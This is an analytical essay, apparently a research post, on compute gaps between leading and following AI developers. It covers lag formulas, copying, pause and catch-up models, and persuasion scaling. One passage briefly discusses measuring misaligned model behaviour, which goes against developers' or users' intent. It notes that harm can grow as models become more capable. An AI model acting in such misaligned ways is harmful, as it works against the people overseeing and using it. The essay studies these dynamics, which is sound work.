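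Returns to post-training compute may have been steeper at first, because developers had spent so little on it. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's focus on post-training. By the compute estimates above, it used about a third as much. With k at 0.168 and equal methods, that would have lowered its score by 0.19 units, yet it scored 0.56 units higher. The time horizon shows a similar pattern across generations. According to Epoch AI, it rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first jump took roughly a hundred times more compute and the second about three times more.

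This means the compute ratio matters less to a follower for a while after someone finds a new way to improve models that takes little compute, until the leader scales it up too. But finding such a method is expensive. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

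### Political persuasion

Capability can also be measured by how far a model's messages move people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and tested them in a survey experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count added 1.26 points, or 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size. Adding quadratic and cubic terms did not improve the fit. This is one of the few studies to test the logarithmic shape directly, though it used parameter count instead of compute.

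The line still seems to flatten for the largest models. It predicts a difference of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, the size that the study assumed for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In direct comparisons, neither of these was significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. Larger models were better mainly at writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these two skills, size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. The 2024 study therefore forecast that static messages would soon reach a ceiling in persuasiveness, which is a stronger claim than a logarithmic law, since such a law has no ceiling.

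The results for persuasion in conversation were different. The 2025 study ran experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and most people in the treatment groups talked with a model that tried to persuade them. Across 17 base models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect. The increase was 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25) among open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, but 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models that the developers had post-trained themselves. Mixing post-training recipes hid the effect of compute here, whereas on the Ho index it exaggerated the effect.

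Post-training mattered more than size for persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in a head-to-head test. Hackenburg and colleagues predict a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute over current frontier models. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, which used about 50 times the compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can close the whole gap in persuasion through good post-training, provided the leader doesn't do the same.

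*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The ceiling forecast for static messages clearly doesn't apply to conversation. But the study compares AI with people and doesn't report how persuasiveness changes with compute. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length, so much of the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver quickly.

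### The choice of scale

Whether returns count as logarithmic depends in part on the units used to measure capability. Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve to connect capability to scores, but a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did about as well in their tests on held-out data. The scores alone therefore don't determine how far apart two models should be on the capability scale.

The difference shows when they translate their index into time horizons. The best fit is

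$$T = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

and it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Substituting C = k ln F + b gives

$$T \propto F^{\,3.69k} = F^{\,0.62}$$

So the same models' index scores grow with the logarithm of compute, while their time horizons in hours grow as a power of compute, with an exponent a little above one half. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have about a quarter of the leader's time horizon, and the gap in hours would widen, as Fogelson and colleagues expect. The exponent is rough because the fit between index and time horizon pools models from many developers.

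Redwood Research's human scale has a similar problem. In a profession of two million people, moving up one standard deviation from the median takes a worker from about rank 1,000,000 to rank 300,000. Moving from three standard deviations above the median to four takes the worker from rank 2,700 to rank 63. If a tenfold cut in compute lowers capability by one standard deviation, it worsens rank by a factor of about three in the middle of the profession and more than forty near the top.

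None of these conversions changes the order of the models. If a follower's new model matches the one the leader released last spring, the two are equal on the index, in hours and in rank. The calendar lag is therefore safer to compare across measures than the size of the gap, as long as the measures rank the models in the same order.

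## How many months is the gap, and what happens to it when scaling slows?

The calendar lag doesn't depend on the shape of returns, so a short calculation can turn a compute ratio into months. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G every year. The follower uses the same methods and grows just as fast, but always has 1/r of the leader's compute. As long as more effective compute always means more capability, the follower's best model matches the one the leader had when the leader's effective compute was at the follower's present level. If that was τ years ago, then

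$$\frac{G^{t}}{r} = G^{\,t-\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{\ln r}{\ln G}$$

Both developers move along the same capability curve, so its shape does not affect the lag in months between them. Logarithmic returns, the loss formula and the S-curves all give the same lag but very different capability gaps.

With the growth rates given earlier (fivefold a year for training compute and 2.8-fold, rounded up to three, for methods), G is 15, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by

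$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 15} = \frac{2.303}{2.708} = 0.85 \text{ years}$$

or about 10 months. The lag is 3 months at r = 2 and 20 months at r = 100, since squaring the ratio doubles the lag. The pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain, but the lag isn't very sensitive to it. It would be 12 months if methods improved efficiency twofold a year and 8 months if they improved it sixfold. All of these figures are illustrations, like the others that follow from the formula, and they don't describe any real pair of developers.

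The gap in capability, as benchmarks measure it, may be shorter than ten months. Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer with a tenth of the compute loses 70% of a year's frontier progress. That implies a lag of a little over 8 months, or under 7 at the faster pace they found after April 2024. Effective compute alone could raise their index that fast only if G were about 60. Part of the rise came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which their estimate of returns leaves out.

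Copying shortens the lag. If the follower needs m times less compute than the leader did for the same capability, because it borrows methods or trains on the leader's outputs, the formula becomes

$$\tau = \frac{\ln (r/m)}{\ln G}$$

At r = 10 and m = 4 the calculated lag falls to about 4 months, and at m = 10 it falls to zero. Copying can't eliminate the actual lag, because that takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood a closed model's innovations on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept advancing.

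### When compute stops growing

Scaling could slow because larger orders of compute take longer to fill, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year.

Suppose compute stopped growing for both developers while methods kept improving threefold a year. G would fall from 15 to 3, and the lag at r = 10 would gradually rise from 10 months to 25. The rise would be gradual because the follower would first have to work through the levels the leader had reached before the stop, but at the new, slower pace. The lag would lengthen by about 7 months a year and level off at 25 months after just over two years, which is how long methods take to improve tenfold.

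Meanwhile, the capability gap would stay at k with logarithmic returns, and on the loss curve it would keep shrinking, though more slowly than before. A follower could therefore go from ten months behind to two years behind without getting any worse relative to the leader.

The table gives the lag in months under three growth rates.

| What grows each year | G | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 10, m = 4 | r = 100 |
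|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute fivefold, methods threefold | 15 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Constant spending: chips 1.4-fold cheaper, methods threefold | 4.2 | 6 | 19 | 8 | 39 |
| Methods threefold only | 3 | 8 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

If the leader's compute stopped growing but the follower's kept growing, and the two still shared methods, the compute ratio would shrink fivefold a year. A tenfold ratio would close in ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. With m = 4, the follower would catch up after about 7 months.

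The case where compute stops growing for both leader and follower assumes that methods keep improving as fast as before, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test new methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats the interaction between compute and methods as an open question, and the effect of export controls on chips also depends on the answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes a stronger position, with a model in which growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. OpenAI's total research compute and the time horizon of its models did grow at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, but two series that rose steadily over the same years can't establish that one drove the other, so the proportionality comes mostly from the theory.

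If algorithmic progress slowed to twofold a year, the lag at r = 10 would grow towards 40 months. If it stopped along with compute growth, neither developer would advance, and the lag would grow by a month every month. A lag of 25 months is therefore close to the minimum to expect if compute growth stops completely, unless the follower finds more to copy.

### How capabilities spread while the leader moves on

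Pilz and colleagues illustrate their access and performance effects with a large investor in compute, a secondary developer and an individual researcher, who all want to train a model with some "Capability X". Better chips and methods bring that capability within reach of the large investor first, then the secondary developer, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has gone well beyond it.

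If all three developers in the example each spend a constant amount, as Pilz and colleagues assume at first, only cheaper chips and better methods raise their effective compute, and G is about 4.2. By the formula, a developer with a tenth of the large investor's budget reaches Capability X 19 months after the large investor, and one with a hundredth reaches it after 39 months. By then, the large investor has increased its own effective compute by the same factor, 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

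In a summary of *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before many groups with fewer resources can reproduce a capability. If the capability is dangerous, governments and the leading developer have that long to build defences. The period lengthens when scaling slows, though copying shortens it.

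In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor spends a constant amount, that all actors benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. They later relax these assumptions. The lag formula doesn't require constant spending, only that the two budgets grow at the same rate. In practice, large investors have raised their spending faster than others, which increases the ratio between the budgets.

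Equal access to efficiency gains matters more to the formula. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms for GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023, and that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. If methods improve by a factor A each year and reach the follower d years late, the lag becomes

$$\tau = \frac{\ln r + d \ln A}{\ln G}$$

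With A = 3 and G = 15, a six-month delay adds only 2.4 months to the lag, because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits. If compute has stopped growing, G equals A and the same delay adds the full six months. Keeping methods secret therefore adds more to a leader's lead when scaling slows.

The third assumption fails whenever a developer sells access to its model or releases the weights. Releasing the weights lets anyone use the capability immediately, though it doesn't enable them to train the next model.

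The lag in months is also less informative when performance is near its ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer who only now matches last year's best score is a year behind but has nearly the same accuracy as the leader.

### When the leader's models speed up its research

The formula's strongest assumption is that leader and follower progress at the same rate. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would not match that rate on its own. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates how much slower it would be, using the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate its own development. The post compares a developer with the same developer given a tenth of the compute for experiments, automated researchers and training, and holds compute fixed in both cases from then on. Progress is at first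 ten times slower, because each training operation contributes as much as before but there are a tenth as many. The rate then partly recovers as better methods accumulate. Overall, the developer with less compute takes about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) to make the same progress.

A follower moving at a sixth of the leader's speed would fall ten months further behind every year. Real followers have stayed within months of the frontier, which suggests that they borrow a lot, although growing budgets have helped too.

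A leader could also pull away by using its own models for research. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the leader could deploy more automated workers, and more capable ones, to improve its hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI also notes that running more copies of the best models could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays fixed.

Suppose, for example, that a leader's models double the speed of its algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to ninefold, and that the follower gets none of the benefit. The leader's effective compute now grows 45-fold a year, while the follower's still grows 15-fold. With logarithmic returns, the capability gap starts widening immediately, by about half of k each year. The calendar lag doesn't change for the first ten months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the speed-up, so anyone tracking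 only the lag would miss the change during that time. After that, the lag grows by about three and a half months a year, reaching 14 months two years after the speed-up began.

If the leader's new methods leaked immediately, both developers would grow 45-fold a year and the lag would settle at about 7 months, shorter than before. Faster research lengthens a lead only to the extent that the leader keeps the results secret.

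Plenty of evidence shows that leading developers use AI heavily in research. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced an OpenAI chart on 6 September. It shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from nearly zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, with most of the rise after late July. Willison guesses that staff got access around then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were using it before any competitor could, an advantage of the kind that would make growth unequal. But the chart measures use, and researchers can spend more on agents without discovering much more.

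Surveys come closer to measuring speed. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an August forecast from the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's employees reported that the coding speedup they got from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times over seven months. The forecasters think the employees probably overestimate the effect, but they take the trend seriously because a constant bias would not produce such a steep rise.

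Even a true fourfold gain in coding would speed up research by less than fourfold. If coding were half of the work and nothing else got faster, the whole would take 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% of the time, a speed-up of 1.6. Doubling the speed of research, as in the example above, would require coding to be two thirds of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met this limit, with human review of code now the bottleneck. Faster coding also doesn't shorten experiments that need scarce compute.

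In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The later figures on spending and coding speed are consistent with a growing effect, but they come from the developers themselves and none measures how fast effective compute grows. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two researchers at an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, introduces economic models of AI speeding up AI research and treats an acceleration as not yet established. Followers can also rent the leader's released coding agents, so the leader's advantage comes only from using them more and from models it has not released.

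A lead could also widen through economic feedback. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* analyses when such feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting one, a situation it defines by asymmetries that widen over time. The size of a lead at one date therefore isn't enough to tell whether it will last.

### What the lag means for a pause

A leader that wants to pause improving its models and work on safety needs to know the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to draw level. This can differ considerably from the calendar lag. In the growth formula the two are equal: if the leader halts and the follower's effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, a tenfold lead closes in the same 10 months. But part of that growth came from the leader's methods and models, so the follower could slow down once the leader stops producing new ones to copy, and catching up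 could take longer.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. It argues that catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It presents both figures as judgements and doesn't derive them.

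Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November scenario paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this reasoning into a model. The follower advances through its own research at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining capability gap D each month. Once the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -(a + \delta D)$$

Starting from a gap D₀, it reaches zero after

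$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{\delta D_0}{a}$$

where u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its calendar lag was D₀/(a + δD₀), and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{T^{*}}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

The ratio is 1 without diffusion and always higher with it, because the follower has less left to borrow as it gets closer. At u = 3.9 the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. It closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the remaining 31%.

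The factor of two is an assumption. Gan took the lag and the one-year catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the rates of research and diffusion to reproduce them. In the full model, where research also accelerates, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress to match those figures. Gan says nobody has measured this share. With constant speeds and the same one-year catch-up time, the share would be 94% for a lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight.

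The calibrated follower also does its own research more slowly than a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would. Its research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute, because research speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of compute. A tenth of the compute would give 32%. Gan also reports variants in which the follower still starts six months behind but does more of its own research and borrows less. It catches up in 9.1 months at 27% of the leader's pace and in 7.6 months at 42%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute falls between the two, so the leader could pause for eight or nine months instead of twelve. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would need only 4.4 months, less than its lag, because the leader had less compute when it made the same progress.

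If both sides agree to pause but keep installing chips, the time available to detect a violation and respond also shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Under that assumption, a follower that secretly resumed work after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that resumed after two years would catch up in 5.7 months, even though the visible capability gap would not have changed during the pause.

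A leader can lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up by giving it less to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Anthropic, which competes with the developers it wants to restrict, makes a much stronger claim for such measures in *2028 AI leadership*, that acting against distillation and export-control evasion could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. At G = 15, a lead of 12 months requires an effective compute ratio of 15, and a lead of 24 months requires 225. Stopping all copying at r = 10 would give a lead of only 10 months, so the upper end of Anthropic's range needs a far larger compute ratio or much slower growth.

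A leader doesn't have to halt completely. Gan shows that it stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the calibration, that takes under 1% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But the lead becomes so thin that almost no time remains to react if something goes wrong. Losing the lead might also matter less than leaders fear. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader waits 36 months and the follower overtakes it, then slows down because it no longer benefits from borrowing. The leader restarts with the chips it has accumulated and is still first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

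The benefit of a pause also depends on the follower. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops alone at full speed. From this, Gan calculates an 80% chance if both countries race and a 29% chance if the leader pauses for a year to do safety research. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower instead continues to the end, the pause only lowers the chance from 99% to 94%.

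## Can a developer on a fixed budget catch a leader whose budget keeps growing?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the two budgets grow at the same rate, but the leaders' budgets have grown faster than most developers can match. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. The budget of a university or small company doesn't grow like this, so its compute shrinks relative to the leader's every year. Two MIT papers examine whether such a developer can still catch up.

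### A follower with $1,000

Gundlach and colleagues take an extreme case. The follower spends $1,000 on a training run, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the price they assume, and never raises its budget. The leader starts with the same $1,000. Three factors then raise effective compute each year:

- Hardware improves, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations. Both developers benefit.
- Better methods make each operation 2.8 times as productive, again for both.
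- The leader's spending grows 3.57-fold. Training compute at the frontier grew fivefold a year, and dividing that by the 1.4 from cheaper chips leaves 3.57.

The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Putting both into the loss formula gives the gap after t years:

$$\Delta L(t) = A\left(3.92^{t}\,C_0\right)^{-\alpha} - A\left(14^{t}\,C_0\right)^{-\alpha}$$

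Here C₀ is the starting compute, and A = 1070 and α = 0.155 are the constants from the loss formula.

| Year | Leader's spending per run | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

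The leader's reducible loss falls by about 34% a year and the follower's by 19%. This opens a gap at first, while the leader has plenty of loss left to remove, but by year 10 the leader has almost none. The gap can never be larger than the follower's reducible loss, which keeps falling however much the leader spends, because chips and methods improve for everyone.

Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

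$$t^{*} = \frac{\ln(\ln b / \ln a)}{\alpha\,\ln(b/a)}$$

where a = 3.92 is the yearly growth factor of the follower's effective compute and b = 14 is the leader's. With these values, the gap peaks after 3.3 years at 0.202. Gundlach and colleagues call this an inflection point, though it is a maximum. With the older exponent of 0.057 the peak comes after about 9 years, which they round to 10.

The timing barely depends on how fast the leader spends. At threefold growth, You's figure for OpenAI, the peak comes after 3.5 years and reaches 0.18. At Anthropic's fourfold, it comes after 3.3 years and reaches 0.21. (Both figures cover more than training, so they are only a rough guide to how fast spending on training runs grows.)

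The time it takes the gap to peak doesn't depend on C₀, the follower's starting compute. It is counted from the year when the follower's budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 2017 for $1,000. For a budget the size of GPT-2's, $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, they expect the peak in the early to mid 2020s. The height of the peak does depend on C₀. A follower that starts with 10^24 FLOP would have a peak gap of about 0.05, a quarter of the $1,000 follower's.

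The follower falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss closes. In year t it has the effective compute that the leader had in year 0.52t, so after ten years it is almost five years behind. The follower catches up in this model in the sense that being five years behind eventually makes little difference to loss.

The model's long-run results also assume spending that nobody could sustain. The leader would pay nearly $200 billion for one training run in year 15 and $110 trillion in year 20. Gundlach and colleagues find that the results change little if the leader's spending grows more slowly or stops growing after five years. With the constants above, stopping growth completely would leave a gap of 0.064 in year 10 instead of 0.088.

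### Evidence from prices and parameter counts

In one of two checks for convergence among real models, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The gap was largest in 2023 and 2024 and then closed quickly.

That fits their separate model of a user who runs models without training them. They assume that the effective size of the model a user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices fall. Training compute rises with the square of model size, because developers also train larger models on more text. The compute used to train the largest model the user can afford therefore rises about 81-fold a year, even before counting better training methods, compared with 14-fold for the leader. The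 user can soon afford to run the leader's model, and the gap falls to zero. Prices may be falling even faster. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of scoring at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond falls 13-fold a year.

 

A low price can reflect thin margins or a model that a rich developer trained and then shrank, so it doesn't show what a developer with little compute can build. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so the gap on it has to close eventually. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) calls the price data suggestive but sparse.

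Gundlach and colleagues had no estimates of training compute, so they used parameter counts instead and looked at models with 7 billion parameters. The result was inconclusive, though if anything the gap between these models and the best ones stayed constant or widened. They argue that this fits their theory, because 7-billion-parameter models were state of the art around 2023, so the gap should peak around 2027. The 2023 date is doubtful, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. An earlier start would put the peak in the past, and a gap that is still widening would then count against the theory. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of training compute, because developers now train small models on far more text than they used to.

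### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, asks which measures of ability lead to convergence. Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure P that rises smoothly with effective compute, or at least never falls. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. They call the measure "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates and every starting point,

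$$P(b^{t}C_0) - P(a^{t}C_0) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

and "mighty" if the gap doesn't vanish.

Every measure with an upper bound is meek, meaning that the gap between the leader's score and the follower's shrinks to zero. Both scores rise with compute and neither can pass the ceiling, so they approach the same limit as both developers' compute grows without limit. This applies to benchmark scores and to the loss with its sign flipped. It holds however fast the leader spends, provided that the follower's effective compute also grows without limit.

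Unbounded measures converge only if they grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see why, look at the distance between the two developers on that scale:

$$\ln\ln(b^{t}C_0) - \ln\ln(a^{t}C_0) = \ln\frac{t\ln b + \ln C_0}{t \ln a + \ln C_0} \;\to\; \ln\frac{\ln b}{\ln a}$$

When the two developers' budgets diverge exponentially, the distance between them in log log C approaches a constant as t grows, regardless of their starting compute. For growth of 14-fold and 3.92-fold, that constant is 0.66. If the ratio of their compute is fixed instead, they stay a constant distance apart in log C. In both cases, the gap in ability is roughly the distance times the slope of the ability measure P(C) on that scale, so the gap goes to zero only if the slope does. The last step of the proof shows that the slope against log log C goes to zero exactly when P(C) divided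 by log log C does.

The theorem for unbounded measures requires that this slope eventually moves in only one direction. Without that condition, a measure could rise in rare sudden jumps and still grow very slowly on average. The gap would reopen each time the leader made a jump before the follower did.

Very few useful measures grow more slowly than log log C. Going from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP raises ln ln C by only 0.69. Logarithmic returns are far faster, so a gap that would stay constant at a fixed compute ratio grows when the budgets diverge. If the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year and the follower's doesn't grow, the gap widens by

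$$k\log_{10} 3.57 \approx 0.55\,k \text{ per year}$$

With the k that Ho and colleagues estimate from the Llama families, the follower falls about 0.21 units further behind each year on their index, which is nearly 40% of the annual rise in the best model's score.

Fogelson and colleagues show that the same measures also converge if the budgets grow as different powers of time instead of exponentially, because replacing time with its logarithm turns one case into the other. Convergence then takes much longer. They also note that exponential spending needs revenue to keep up, and that the compute ratio would otherwise stop growing.

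### One ability measured in two ways

The same improvement can look like convergence or divergence, depending on the unit. Take a model that has to complete a task of many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that it gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is then

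$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and at p = 0.999 it has an even chance of completing 693. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore multiplies the number of steps by ten.

The table applies this formula to the $1,000 follower and its leader. It treats each step as one prediction from the loss formula, so p = e^−L, where L is the reducible loss. An accuracy of 99% counts as two nines.

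| Year | Follower's accuracy per step | Leader's accuracy per step | Gap in points | Gap in nines | Follower's horizon (steps) | Leader's horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.5% | 89.6% | 15.1 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 90.3% | 98.6% | 8.3 | 0.84 | 6.8 | 49 |
| 15 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 3.3 | 1.28 | 20 | 377 |

Between years 5 and 15, the follower closes most of the gap in points, but the leader's horizon grows from under 3 times the follower's to 19 times. Both results come from the same two loss curves.

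Sinha and colleagues tested how far this reasoning holds by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers and asking them to keep a running total as each turn named a new word. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The formula assumes constant accuracy, but models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided that problem. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without writing out its reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. A follower can therefore extend its models' horizon considerably with a better training method as well as with more compute.

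The same split appears in games, where a player's win rate against any opponent is capped at 100% but its playing strength may have no ceiling. Suppose playing strength is proportional to effective compute, and the leader and follower both start out as strong as some fixed opponent. After five years, the follower beats that opponent 99.9% of the time and the leader does slightly better, but the follower wins only about one in 580 games against the leader.

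Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of unit with two software engineers. One checks the code that a model writes every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch. The leader's advantage for this engineer shrinks over time, because a batch can't have fewer than zero errors. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep paying for the better model. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to misaligned behaviour, which goes against what a model's developers or users intend. A test may measure how often it occurs, which can't exceed 100%. But if more capable models do more damage each time, the expected harm can grow without limit even while the frequency falls.

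They also simulate the split with METR's time horizons, starting leader and follower together at GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same curve at 55% of the speed. Running the simulation with their published constants gives a gap in success rates that peaks at 34 points in late 2026 on one-hour tasks and at 47 points around the start of 2028 on four-hour tasks. By 2030 the gap on four-hour tasks falls to 32 points, although the leader's horizon is about 320 hours and the follower's about 8. They present these results as stylized estimates, not forecasts.

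### The time horizon at a tenth of the compute

The standard follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If time horizon varies with compute C as C^γ, the follower's horizon is 10^−γ times the leader's. Four ways of estimating γ give very different results. The last column shows the follower's horizon when the leader's is ten hours.

| Basis for the estimate | Exponent γ | Follower's share of the leader's horizon | Follower's horizon |
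|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the error rate in the loss formula | 0.155 | 70% | 7.0 hours |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | 0.454 | 35% | 3.5 hours |
| Ho index converted into hours | 0.62 | 24% | 2.4 hours |
| Horizon growing 8-fold a year, effective compute 15-fold | 0.77 | 17% | 1.7 hours |

The 70% estimate follows from Fogelson and colleagues' argument that the horizon is roughly proportional to one over the error rate per step. The error rate falls in line with the reducible loss, so the horizon grows with training compute at the same small exponent. The estimate is derived from pretraining loss and leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

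The 17% at the other end of the range comes from trends over time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled every four months, or eightfold a year. Dividing ln 8 by ln 15 gives an exponent of 0.77, which attributes all growth in the horizon to the 15-fold growth in effective compute. If post-training contributed gains not included in the 15-fold figure, the exponent is too high and the follower's share too low.

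*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives the most direct estimate, because it compares models of different sizes within a family. It fits a single slope to 30 data points from the two families, which explains about 95% of the variation after adjusting for how efficiently each developer split its compute between parameters and text. Most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the Llama models' horizons were measured less carefully than METR usually does. The trend also flattens somewhat at the top. If the exponent falls with scale, a follower near the frontier would keep more than 35% of the leader's horizon.

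The family estimate doesn't fit easily with recent growth in the horizon. With an exponent of 0.454, an eightfold rise in the horizon requires almost a hundredfold rise in effective compute, far above the 15-fold assumed here. Either methods have improved much faster than estimates from pretraining suggest, or some of the growth comes from a source that comparisons within a model family don't capture. If methods have improved that much faster, the calendar lag at r = 10 would be about six months instead of ten.

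A given ratio of horizons also doesn't always mean the same difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A follower with a third of the leader's horizon would therefore be close behind a leader at 30 minutes, but further behind one at 5 hours.

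The exponent also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If so, the exponent for real work is lower than 0.77, and a follower is at less of a disadvantage there than on METR's tasks.

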